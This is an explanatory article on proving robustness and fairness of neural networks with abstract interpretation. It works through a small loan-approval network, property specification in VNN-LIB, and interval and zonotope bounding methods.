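# Proving robustness and fairness of neural networks with abstract representations, and what the proofs say about unseen data

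## Neural networks, sets of inputs and sound approximation

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving how a neural network behaves on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network or find an input that violates it. Testing runs the network on one example at a time, while a verifier handles the whole set at once, even if the set is infinite. Researchers call the statement a property, or specification, and it always has the form "every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set". The most important properties here are robustness (small changes to an input don't change the network's answer) and fairness (an attribute such as sex or race has no effect on the answer).

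Many verifiers rely on abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s about ordinary computer programs. They enclose a set of inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, and pass the shape through the network layer by layer. If every point in the final shape is acceptable, so is every output the network can produce from the original set.

Such a proof shows less than full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi, and that this is why people use neural networks for these tasks. They can still specify some of the behaviour they want. For example, a verifier might prove that a small change in an applicant's declared income would not reverse a loan approval, but it cannot prove that the applicant will repay.

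### The network as a function

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed numbers (its weights), adds the results and another fixed number (its bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A layer with input values z, a table of weights W and biases b computes ReLU(Wz + b). Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of the form Wz + b.

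Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) rewrites a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with a large table W. The same few weights recur in row after row of W, and every other entry is zero.

Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on example data. Verification usually starts after training, when the weights are fixed. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so a verifier can ignore it. The verifier uses the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin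 is positive.

A very small loan-approval network will serve as the running example. Its inputs are income x1 and savings x2, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a protected attribute s, which is 0 or 1 and should not affect the decision. It computes:

```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 − x2 + 0.2s
m  = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2)
```

The network approves the loan if m > 0 and refuses it otherwise. ReLU(h1) acts as the score for approval and ReLU(h2) as the score for refusal, so m is the margin for an approved applicant. This formula is too simple for real lending, but it has weights, a hidden layer, ReLUs and a decision, and a reader can check every number by hand.

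An applicant with income 0.6, savings 0.3 and s = 0 has h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.3. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. This gives m = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the network approves. An applicant with income 0.2, savings 0.5 and s = 0 has h1 = 0.7 and h2 = −0.3. The second ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so m = 0.7.

### What a test score leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a finite collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Even the loan network has infinitely many possible applicants, and if it approves two of them, that does not prove it would approve the applicants in between.

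Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can classify an image correctly and still misclassify a nearly identical one, contrary to a long-held assumption. They took correctly classified images and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. For every network and every image they studied, they found such a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

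Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits show why ordinary testing had missed the problem. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could barely read the digits, the network classified 51% of a sample correctly. Szegedy and colleagues describe the adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. Testing with random noise can therefore find no errors in a network that misclassifies an adversarial version of every image.

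Some of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures, or networks trained on different data, so the pockets were not a quirk of one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and added that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. The paper is about attacks and defences, but its remark about test results applies equally to verification.

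The number of inputs partly explains why a small change can flip a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d inputs, with random weights of typical size 1. The score of an input x is then roughly as large as the length of x, written ‖x‖. Moving x a distance δ in the worst direction changes the score by about δ√d, because the contributions of all d weights add up. A move of about ‖x‖/√d can therefore flip the sign. For a 28-by-28 image, d is 784, and the move is about one twenty-eighth of the length of the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of this order, and that a single step of gradient descent finds one with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth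 activation functions, which excludes ReLU (earlier work had covered fully connected ReLU networks). It doesn't establish how training changes the effect, but it suggests that the sensitivity comes with high-dimensional layered functions and is not just a fault of particular training data.

Trying every input is infeasible. Gehr and colleagues consider an image of the digit 8 in which 84 bright pixels can each be brightened independently. At ordinary computer precision, this gives more than 10^1154 different images. Their analyser, AI2, proved in a single pass that a convolutional network labels all of them 8.

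### Enclosing what the network can reach

The theory behind that single pass comes from *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977), which proposed it as a common foundation for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The theory applies to neural networks because they are programs, and their structure is simple. *Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020) writes out a small ReLU network as about a dozen lines of code, each of which either computes a weighted sum or replaces a negative value with zero. The code has no loops, which cause much of the difficulty in analysing ordinary software.

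An abstract element is a finite description of a possibly infinite set. For example, the pair [0, 10] describes every real number from 0 to 10. If a is an abstract element, γ(a) is the set it describes. An abstract domain is a family of abstract elements, such as all boxes.

An abstract transformer is a rule that applies a layer's operation to a description of a set of values, such as an interval, rather than to individual values. For the function f(x) = x + 1, the rule adds 1 to both ends of the interval, so [0, 10] becomes [1, 11], and two additions cover infinitely many inputs. A transformer f# for a function f is sound if, for every element a and every x in γ(a), the value f(x) lies in γ(f#(a)). The result must include every value that f produces from inputs in γ(a), but it may also include others.

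The method is practical because composing sound transformers gives another sound transformer. If the first layer's transformer is sound, the first layer's output for any input in the starting set lies in the first enclosure. If the second layer's transformer is also sound, the second layer's output lies in the second enclosure, and so on to the end of the network. Developers of a verifier therefore only have to justify one rule for each type of layer, and the rules then work for any network that combines those types.

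To prove a property, the verifier encloses the input set in a shape, passes that shape through the layers and checks whether the result lies entirely inside the set of acceptable outputs. Suppose an applicant is at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, and income and savings can each vary by up to 0.05. Income then lies in [0.55, 0.65] and savings in [0.25, 0.35], so h1 lies in [0.8, 1.0] and h2 in [0.2, 0.4]. The smallest m these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive, so the network approves every applicant in the region. This proves local robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, here with ε = 0.05 for income and savings.

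The enclosure was a little too wide, since the true minimum of m in that region is 0.5, but this did not affect the proof. On a larger set, the extra width can make the proof fail. For example, the network approves everyone with s = 0 and savings of at least 0.1, whatever their income, because the smallest margin in this set is 0.1, at income 0 and savings 0.1. But the ranges for the whole set are [0.1, 2] for h1 and [−1, 0.9] for h2. After the ReLU the second range becomes [0, 0.9], so the lower bound on m is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is too low to prove the property. This bound combines the lowest h1, which needs an income of 0, with the highest h2, which needs an income of 1, and no applicant has both. The bound is too low because the intervals don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same income.

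A tighter shape can make a proof of this kind succeed where a looser one fails. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane and the function y = 2x1 − x2. At the four points y is never below −1, and the property to prove is that y is at least −2. The tightest box around the points only gives a lower bound of −3, so the proof fails. A slanted shape called a zonotope gives a lower bound of exactly −2, so the proof succeeds. Tighter shapes take more computing time, and much of the research on verifiers is about this trade-off.

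### Proved, counterexample, unknown

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) lists three possible results from a verifier. The property holds, it fails and the verifier gives a witness, or the result is inconclusive. The property held for the region around (0.6, 0.3). A successful result like this, for one network and one set of inputs, is called a certificate. The result for the savings property was inconclusive, even though the property was true. For an example of failure, suppose s is changed to 1 and the property is that the network approves everyone with savings of at least 0.05. The applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.05 has h1 = 0.65 and h2 = 0.75, so m = −0.1 and the network refuses. This applicant is a counterexample, an input inside the set whose output breaks the property.

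Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. To accept a "proved" verdict, a reader has to trust the verifier or check its reasoning. An "unknown" verdict gives no information about the network. In abstract interpretation, a shape may extend outside the acceptable set because of a real violation or because the approximation is loose, and the final shape alone is not enough to tell which. Program analysts call the second case a false alarm.

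A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A search for adversarial examples is unsound if it stops after a thousand failed attempts and reports that the network is safe. The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is also sound.

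On the web page *Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot notes that for computer programs in general, unsound tools are easy to design, sound tools that always finish are much harder, and tools that are also complete are impossible. Complete methods do exist for ReLU networks, but the computation they need in the worst case grows so fast with network size that most large-scale work uses methods that sometimes leave a property undecided.

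The usual measure for rating a network is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves robust at a stated ε. It counts correctness because a network can be perfectly robust but useless. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a classifier that predicts the same class for every input. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier proves robustness for 800 of these, finds counterexamples for 100 and cannot decide the other 50. The certified accuracy is 80%, but the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust could be anything from 80% to 85%, depending on the undecided cases. A better verifier might therefore raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

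Published verification percentages do not always measure the same thing. Gehr and colleagues report the share of 60 properties per dataset that AI2 verified. They made these properties by combining ten images with six limits on brightening, so the share is not comparable with certified accuracy over a full test set.

### From program proofs to network proofs

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials was correct by breaking it into single instructions and proving a small fact about each. Albarghouthi observes that proofs about neural networks still follow this pattern.

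Practical verification of neural networks grew quickly from 2017, four years after the discovery of adversarial examples. That year, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver that treats a network as a system of linear constraints and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They applied it to networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Also in 2017, Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues proposed verifying safety by systematically searching the neighbourhood of an input for misclassifications.

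In 2018, Gehr and colleagues used abstract interpretation to verify networks of practical size with a system called AI2. On networks of 1,200 neurons or more, AI2 took a few minutes to verify robustness properties that took Reluplex hours. It also handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, but it gave up completeness for this speed. Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, a faster and more precise successor whose guarantees also account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

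Fairness certification became part of the field in 2020, when Caterina Urban and colleagues published Libra, a tool that looks for regions of the input space where a protected attribute changes the decision. In lectures that December, Urban listed fairness alongside stability and safety as goals of verification. By 2025, according to Singh, Laurel and colleagues, verifiers using shapes designed for neural networks could handle networks with up to a million neurons, or more than 100 layers.

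## Writing down the robustness or fairness property

A verifier can only prove a property that someone has stated exactly. "No one should be refused a loan because of a small mistake on the form" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which mistakes count, how small they must be or which outputs are acceptable. An exact property specifies these with two conditions, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition selects the inputs, and their outputs must meet the postcondition.

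Suppose a bank wants the applicant with income 0.6, savings 0.3 and s = 0 to stay approved even if both amounts are wrong by up to 0.2. For the loan network, this becomes:

```
precondition:   0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8,   0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5,   s = 0
postcondition:  m > 0
```

The property is true. The smallest margin in this region is 0.2, and it occurs where savings are 0.1.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the specifications available for neural networks and points out that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. One difficulty with robustness, according to lecture slides by Seshia, is that there is no uniform way to define the adversary, meaning whoever or whatever alters the input. Each definition allows a particular set of alterations, and a proof covers only the alterations allowed by the definition it uses.

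### Robustness around one input

The usual robustness property starts from an input x whose correct class y is known:

```
for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε:   argmax f(x') = y
```

Here f is the network, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖x' − x‖ is the distance between the inputs x and x'. The inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around x.

The shape of the ball depends on the norm, which is the way distance is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so its ball is a box. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. If all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image become brighter by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 2.8. If one black pixel turns white, both distances are 1. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the brighter image and excludes the one with the white pixel, while an L2 ball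 of radius 1 does the opposite. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. A proof for a small L∞ ball does not cover large changes to a single pixel.

ε only has a meaning in the units of the input. If the bank rescales incomes of 0 to 200,000 and savings of 0 to 50,000 to the range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of 10,000 in income but only 2,500 in savings. For images, researchers usually measure ε in brightness levels, of which there are 256. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers in which several problems use an ε of 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255.

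A larger ε makes the property stronger and harder for a network to satisfy. One of the contest's networks for small colour photographs, trained for an ε of 2/255, classifies 83.54% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classifies 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

One can also ask how large ε can get before the decision changes, instead of fixing it in advance. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this the maximal safe radius. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, the network approves everyone within any L∞ distance below 0.3, because it refuses only when savings reach 0. With s = 1, the maximal safe radius is 0.2.

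A property defined on a ball around a known example covers only inputs near that example. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such properties cover the input space only sparsely, although a network in use will very probably receive inputs that are not close to any known example.

### Ranges, directions and physical changes

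Engineers can also write a property without starting from an example. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the *lowest* score.

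Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One concerns an intruder straight ahead, flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition limits the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. Its postcondition is that "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is needed, does not have the lowest score. In the contest, four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to a single network each, which gives 186 verification problems.

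These properties cover whole regions of flight states, including states that no recorded flight contains. They do not cover states outside the ranges the engineers chose, and they apply to one piece of advice at a time. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move afterwards. Another set of problems in the contest, cersyve, accounts for this by building the equations of motion and the control policy into the network under analysis. The verifier then has to show, for every state in a bounded region, that a safety constraint holds and that a system which starts out safe remains safe.

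Monotonicity is a property about direction. It requires that raising one input, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output:

```
for all x, x':   if x'i ≥ xi and x'k = xk for every other k,   then f(x') ≥ f(x)
```

For a lender, monotonicity could mean that extra savings never reduce an applicant's margin. The loan network satisfies this property for savings and income. A network that gives everyone the same score also satisfies it, because the property doesn't require the output to rise. It also doesn't limit how sharply the output may jump. Designers can combine several kinds of property to fill such gaps. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. It checks whether they are robust around recorded inputs, are monotonic, and follow "if-then" rules that tie certain input ranges to an expected range of lifetimes.

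Some physically simple changes are hard to describe in pixels. In the MetaRoom problems, a camera moves or turns slightly in front of an object in a room, so a single number describes the change. The designers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the room to compute the images along the movement, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives only these pixel ranges. Each image has 5,376 values, so a movement along one line becomes a box with 5,376 dimensions, and nearly all the images in it correspond to no camera position. A proof for the box covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never take. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

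The team behind the verifier Marabou avoided the box by putting an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier. The generator produces slanted versions of a given digit, and the precondition limits the generator's settings. The proof covers only the slants the generator can produce.

### Fairness compares two decisions

The simplest fairness property is dependency fairness: changing only the protected attributes never changes the decision. With x for all the other inputs and s for the protected ones, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define it as follows (they call it individual fairness):

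```
for all x and all s, s':   class(x, s) = class(x, s')
```

For the loan network, this means that the decision must be the same for s = 0 and s = 1 at every combination of income and savings between 0 and 1. The network violates this property. It refuses the earlier applicant with income 0.6, savings 0.05 and s = 1, where the margin is −0.1, but approves the same applicant with s = 0, where the margin is 0.1.

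The bank could reasonably approve or refuse an applicant with savings of 0.05, and neither of these two decisions breaks the property by itself. Finding the violation requires comparing the two runs. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of the same program a hyperproperty. For local robustness, a single run can show a violation, because the formula already contains the correct class y.

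Dependency fairness only compares people who are identical in every other respect. Many researchers want a stronger rule, under which similar people also receive the same decision. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, give each input its own tolerance δ:

```
for all (x, s), (x', s'):   if |xi − x'i| ≤ δi for every i,   then class(x, s) = class(x', s')
```

If every δ is zero, this is dependency fairness again. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a similar definition and gives the example of two people whose ages differ by five years. It compares only people whose protected attributes differ.

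Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.01 for savings and the property holds over the whole unit square. Applicants with savings of 0.30 and 0.31 then get the same decision, as do applicants with 0.31 and 0.32, and so on to both ends of the scale, so the decision can't depend on savings at all. Boetius and Leue point out that a classifier that is robust around every possible input must give all inputs the same class. The same argument applies to fairness, including Biswas and Rajan's version, since a chain of comparisons can alternate between s = 0 and s = 1. If every unprotected input has a tolerance, only a network that approves everyone or refuses everyone can pass.

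One way around this, described by Boetius and Leue, is to limit the change in the scores and leave the class free to change. This allows a network to have a decision boundary, but it also allows some unfair decisions. In the loan network, changing s never moves m by more than 0.2, so the network passes with a limit of 0.2 even though changing s reverses some decisions. Boetius and Leue also describe networks with an extra output for "not robust here", which exempts inputs near the boundary from the comparison.

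Biswas and Rajan's targeted fairness restricts the property to part of the population, such as people in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. In the loan example, the tolerance property holds if it is restricted to applicants with savings of at least 0.2, because the network approves everyone in that range.

Group fairness is a property of approval rates, for example:

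```
| P(approved | s = 0) − P(approved | s = 1) |  ≤  τ
```

Here P is a probability over the people who apply, and τ is the largest gap the bank will accept. Whether this holds depends on who applies as well as on the network's weights. The loan network approves applicants with s = 0 if they have any savings, and applicants with s = 1 if their savings exceed 0.1. If savings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, the approval rates are 100% and 90%. If everyone has savings of at least 0.2, both rates are 100%. If half of the applicants with s = 1 have savings below 0.1, that group's rate drops to 50%. A proof of group fairness therefore also needs a probability distribution over applicants, and it no longer applies if the real applicants are distributed differently.

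Biswas and Rajan also point out that group fairness can hide equally strong discrimination in both directions. For example, a lender might approve people with s = 0 only if their income is above 0.5, and people with s = 1 only if it is 0.5 or lower. If incomes are evenly spread, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, yet changing s would reverse every decision.

### Deleting the protected attribute

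A network that never receives s satisfies dependency fairness automatically, because changing s can't change its decision. Boetius and Leue consider the property too simple as a standard of fairness for this reason. Other inputs can stand in for s. Zhang and Sun note that protected attributes correlate with other inputs in complicated ways, which makes them hard to separate.

Suppose the bank removes s from the loan network and adds a postcode marker p, which is 1 for certain districts. 95% of the people with s = 1 live there, and 5% of the people with s = 0. A network trained on the bank's old decisions might learn this:

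```
h2 = x1 − x2 + 0.2p
```

The proof of dependency fairness is now trivial, since s doesn't appear anywhere. But if savings are again spread evenly in every group and district, the network approves 99.5% of applicants with s = 0 and 90.5% of those with s = 1, a gap of 9 percentage points, down from 10.

One response is to treat the postcode as protected too. This only helps if someone has noticed that the postcode is a proxy for s, and income or savings may be partial proxies too. Another response is counterfactual fairness, which Seshia's slides describe as getting the same decision in the actual world and in a counterfactual one. In the counterfactual world, a person with a different s might also live in a different district, so p has to change along with s. Writing this as a precondition requires a causal model of how s influences the other inputs, which the network doesn't provide.

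### Putting two runs into one network

Most verifiers expect one network and one input. Khedr and Shoukry adapt the comparison to them by placing two copies of the network side by side. If W is a layer's table of weights, the combined layer has this table:

```
| W  0 |
| 0  W |
```

The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other, and a final layer compares their outputs. Boetius and Leue add a small network at the front, which generates the inputs to compare, and another at the end, whose output is at least zero exactly when the results are acceptable. The designers choose the weights of these two networks directly, without training, so that they express the property exactly.

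For the loan network, the front part turns (x1, x2) into (x1, x2, 0) and (x1, x2, 1). The two copies compute the margins m0 and m1, and the last part computes:

```
t = max( min(m0, m1), min(−m0, −m1) )
```

The value t is negative exactly when one margin is positive and the other negative. For income 0.6 and savings 0.05, t is −0.1. Both max and min can be built from ReLUs, for example max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so the combined network is an ordinary ReLU network. The fairness property becomes "t ≥ 0 for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 1", which has the same form as a robustness property. A margin of exactly zero counts as either decision here, whereas the bank treats it as a refusal. The combined network has more than twice as many neurons as the original, and a protected attribute with five values would need five copies of the original.

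### The VNN-LIB format

VNN-LIB is a common text format for giving properties to verifiers. The network itself comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a standard format for trained models. A VNN-LIB file describes a *counterexample*. The verifier answers "sat", for satisfiable, if some input meets all the conditions, and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" means that the property is proved. In version 1.0, the conditions for the loan network's robustness property look like this:

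```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))   ; income
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))   ; savings
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))   ; protected attribute, fixed at 0
(assert (<= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))   ; m is not positive, so the network refuses
```

In VNN-LIB 1.0, names that begin with X stand for inputs, and names that begin with Y stand for outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input list and one output list. Users cannot name a second applicant or a second margin, so they cannot directly write "the same decision for s = 0 and s = 1".

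The workaround was to build a combined network and save it as a new ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the file being verified is then different from the one in use, and that the verifier can't reuse its analysis of one copy for the other. Other properties needed similar workarounds. To compare a network's output with a linear function of its input, the designers of one aircraft-taxiing problem had to add a connection that copies the input into the output.

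Version 1.0 also had no official grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different files. Users couldn't specify what type of numbers the verifier should assume. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) blamed the field for concentrating on efficient algorithms and treating support from programming languages as secondary.

Version 2.0 came out on 14 December 2025, as Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced. It has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and it lets the user declare several networks. After a line with the version number, the loan network's fairness query can now read:

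```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input  A real [3])
  (declare-output M real [1]))

(declare-network loan2
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input  B real [3])
  (declare-output N real [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= A[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[1] 1.0))
(assert (== A[2] 0.0))      ; first applicant: s = 0
(assert (== B[0] A[0]))     ; same income
(assert (== B[1] A[1]))     ; same savings
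(assert (== B[2] 1.0))      ; second applicant: s = 1
(assert (or (and (> M[0] 0.0) (<= N[0] 0.0))
            (and (<= M[0] 0.0) (> N[0] 0.0))))
```

The last condition means that one applicant is approved and the other is refused. A verifier could return "sat" with A = (0.6, 0.05, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.05, 1). The line "equal-to" means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can share its calculations between them. The related "isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The type "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds.

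At the 2026 contest, all 24 problem sets in the main track came in both versions. Four of the six sets in the additional track existed only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. None of the sets Ladner and colleagues describe is about fairness.

### Mistakes in specifications

A verifier will analyse a property even if it is badly chosen. One common mistake is to make ε too large for the distance between the classes. Suppose the correct decision is to refuse an applicant with savings of 0.05 and to approve one with the same income and savings of 0.15. At an ε of 0.05, an applicant with that income and savings of 0.10 lies in both balls, and no network can both refuse and approve that person. A network cannot be robust around two inputs with different correct classes once ε reaches half the distance between them. Above the full distance, each ball also contains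 the other example.

The reference class y can also be wrong. If a picture of a 7 is labelled as a 1, a network can satisfy the property only by repeating the error. Some people use the network's own prediction as the reference instead, but a proof may then show that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Certified accuracy does not count such cases.

Input ranges often include cases that never occur. Biswas and Rajan take the lowest and highest value of each input from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week in a set of US census records. Separate ranges for age and work experience would allow a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience. Fairness comparisons add more such cases. If a person is listed as a "husband", changing only that person's sex produces a combination that hardly any real applicant has.

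In a problem about electricity grids, the changes to the load don't exactly match physical laws, as its designers acknowledge. Another set of problems, on sentences put to chatbots, uses the smallest box around the numerical codes of a sentence's rewordings, and that box also contains points that encode no sentence. A proof over too large a set still holds for the real cases inside it, but a counterexample is harder to interpret because someone has to check whether it could occur. Ranges that are too narrow leave out real cases, so an applicant who works 110 hours a week gets no guarantee.

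It is also easy to get a condition backwards, because VNN-LIB files describe counterexamples. If the file states the desired postcondition, m > 0, instead of its negation, the verifier will return "sat" even for a network that satisfies the property. If the limits on income are swapped, so that it must be at least 0.8 and at most 0.4, the verifier will return "unsat" because no applicant meets the precondition, and that result looks like a proof. With ACAS Xu, it is easy to reverse the comparison between scores, because the lowest score wins, whereas in most classifiers the highest does.

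Missing conditions can be harder to spot. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity requires one input to be larger in the second run, but it doesn't require the other inputs to stay the same. As written, the formula holds only for a network whose output depends on no other input. With s = 0, the loan network gives a margin of 0.6 for income 0.6 and savings 0.3, and a margin of 0.35 for income 0 and savings 0.35. Under the formula for a non-decreasing output, this pair is a counterexample to monotonicity in savings, although extra savings alone never lower anyone's margin.

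## Bounding the outputs with intervals, zonotopes and linear inequalities

To prove a robustness property, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all inputs the precondition allows. If that bound is above zero, the property holds. For a large network, nobody knows the true minimum margin in advance. The bank's property from the previous section, with ε = 0.2 around the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, makes a good test because we know the true minimum there is 0.2.

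Most verifiers bound a network's outputs with intervals, zonotopes or linear inequalities. Each method needs a rule for the affine step, in which a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and a rule for the ReLU that follows. The ReLU rule depends on the range [l, u] of the neuron's input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most 0, the output is always zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is called unstable, and no single straight line describes it over the whole range.

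### Intervals

The interval method stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In a weighted sum, a positive weight w contributes its smallest amount at the lower end of its input's range, and a negative weight does so at the upper end:

```
lower = b + Σ w·l (for w ≥ 0) + Σ w·u (for w < 0)
upper = b + Σ w·u (for w ≥ 0) + Σ w·l (for w < 0)

ReLU:  [l, u]  becomes  [max(0, l), max(0, u)]
```

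In the loan example, income lies in [0.4, 0.8] and savings in [0.1, 0.5]. The rules give:

```
h1        in [0.5, 1.3]
h2        in [−0.1, 0.7]
ReLU(h1)  in [0.5, 1.3]
ReLU(h2)  in [0, 0.7]
m         in [0.5 − 0.7, 1.3 − 0] = [−0.2, 1.3]
```

The lower bound is −0.2, so the property stays undecided. The ranges for h1 and h2 are exact both before and after the ReLU. The error appears only in the last line, which again combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, although these occur at different incomes. This puts the bound 0.4 below the true minimum, a gap equal to the full width of the income range.

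Bounding a network's outputs with intervals takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, so developers also use intervals during training, where they need new bounds at every step.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of the inputs that neurons share. It describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of some noise terms, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The same noise terms appear in the formulas for all the neurons. *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, a 2025 paper on fairness certificates for language models, gives the usual definition:

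```
Z = { c + β1·g1 + ... + βq·gq :  each βj lies between −1 and 1 }
```

Here c lists the centre values, and each generator gj lists how much every neuron's value changes when βj changes. Albarghouthi explains that generators are so named because each one builds the shape by stretching it along one more direction. A box is the special case in which each generator changes only one coordinate (*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, 2022).

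The affine rule multiplies the centre and every generator by the layer's weights and adds the bias to the centre. It loses nothing. For the loan network:

```
x1 = 0.6 + 0.2·β1
x2 = 0.3 + 0.2·β2
h1 = 0.9 + 0.2·β1 + 0.2·β2
h2 = 0.3 + 0.2·β1 − 0.2·β2
```

The verifier finds a neuron's range by adding up the sizes of its noise coefficients. For h2 they add up to 0.4, so h2 lies within 0.4 of its center, between −0.1 and 0.7, as before. The zonotope also records that h1 and h2 both rise with β1, because both depend on the same income. If h2 could never be negative, the income term would cancel in the margin, leaving h1 − h2 = 0.6 + 0.4·β2, and the lower bound would be exactly 0.2.

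But h2 can be slightly negative, so its ReLU is unstable. The ReLU flattens part of the shape, and the result is usually no longer a zonotope. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* proves that finding the exact minimum over a zonotope after just one layer of ReLUs is NP-hard in general, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools therefore enclose the flattened shape in a new zonotope.

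AI2, by Gehr and colleagues, handles each ReLU in turn by cutting the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is negative and a part where it isn't. It sets the neuron to zero in the first part, leaves it unchanged in the second, and encloses both results in one zonotope. The cutting and the joining can both add points that the network never produces, because a piece cut from a zonotope is generally not a zonotope.

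DeepZ, the successor by Singh and colleagues, handles an unstable ReLU in one step:

```
λ = u / (u − l)
μ = −u·l / (2·(u − l))
ReLU(h) = λ·h + μ + μ·βnew
```

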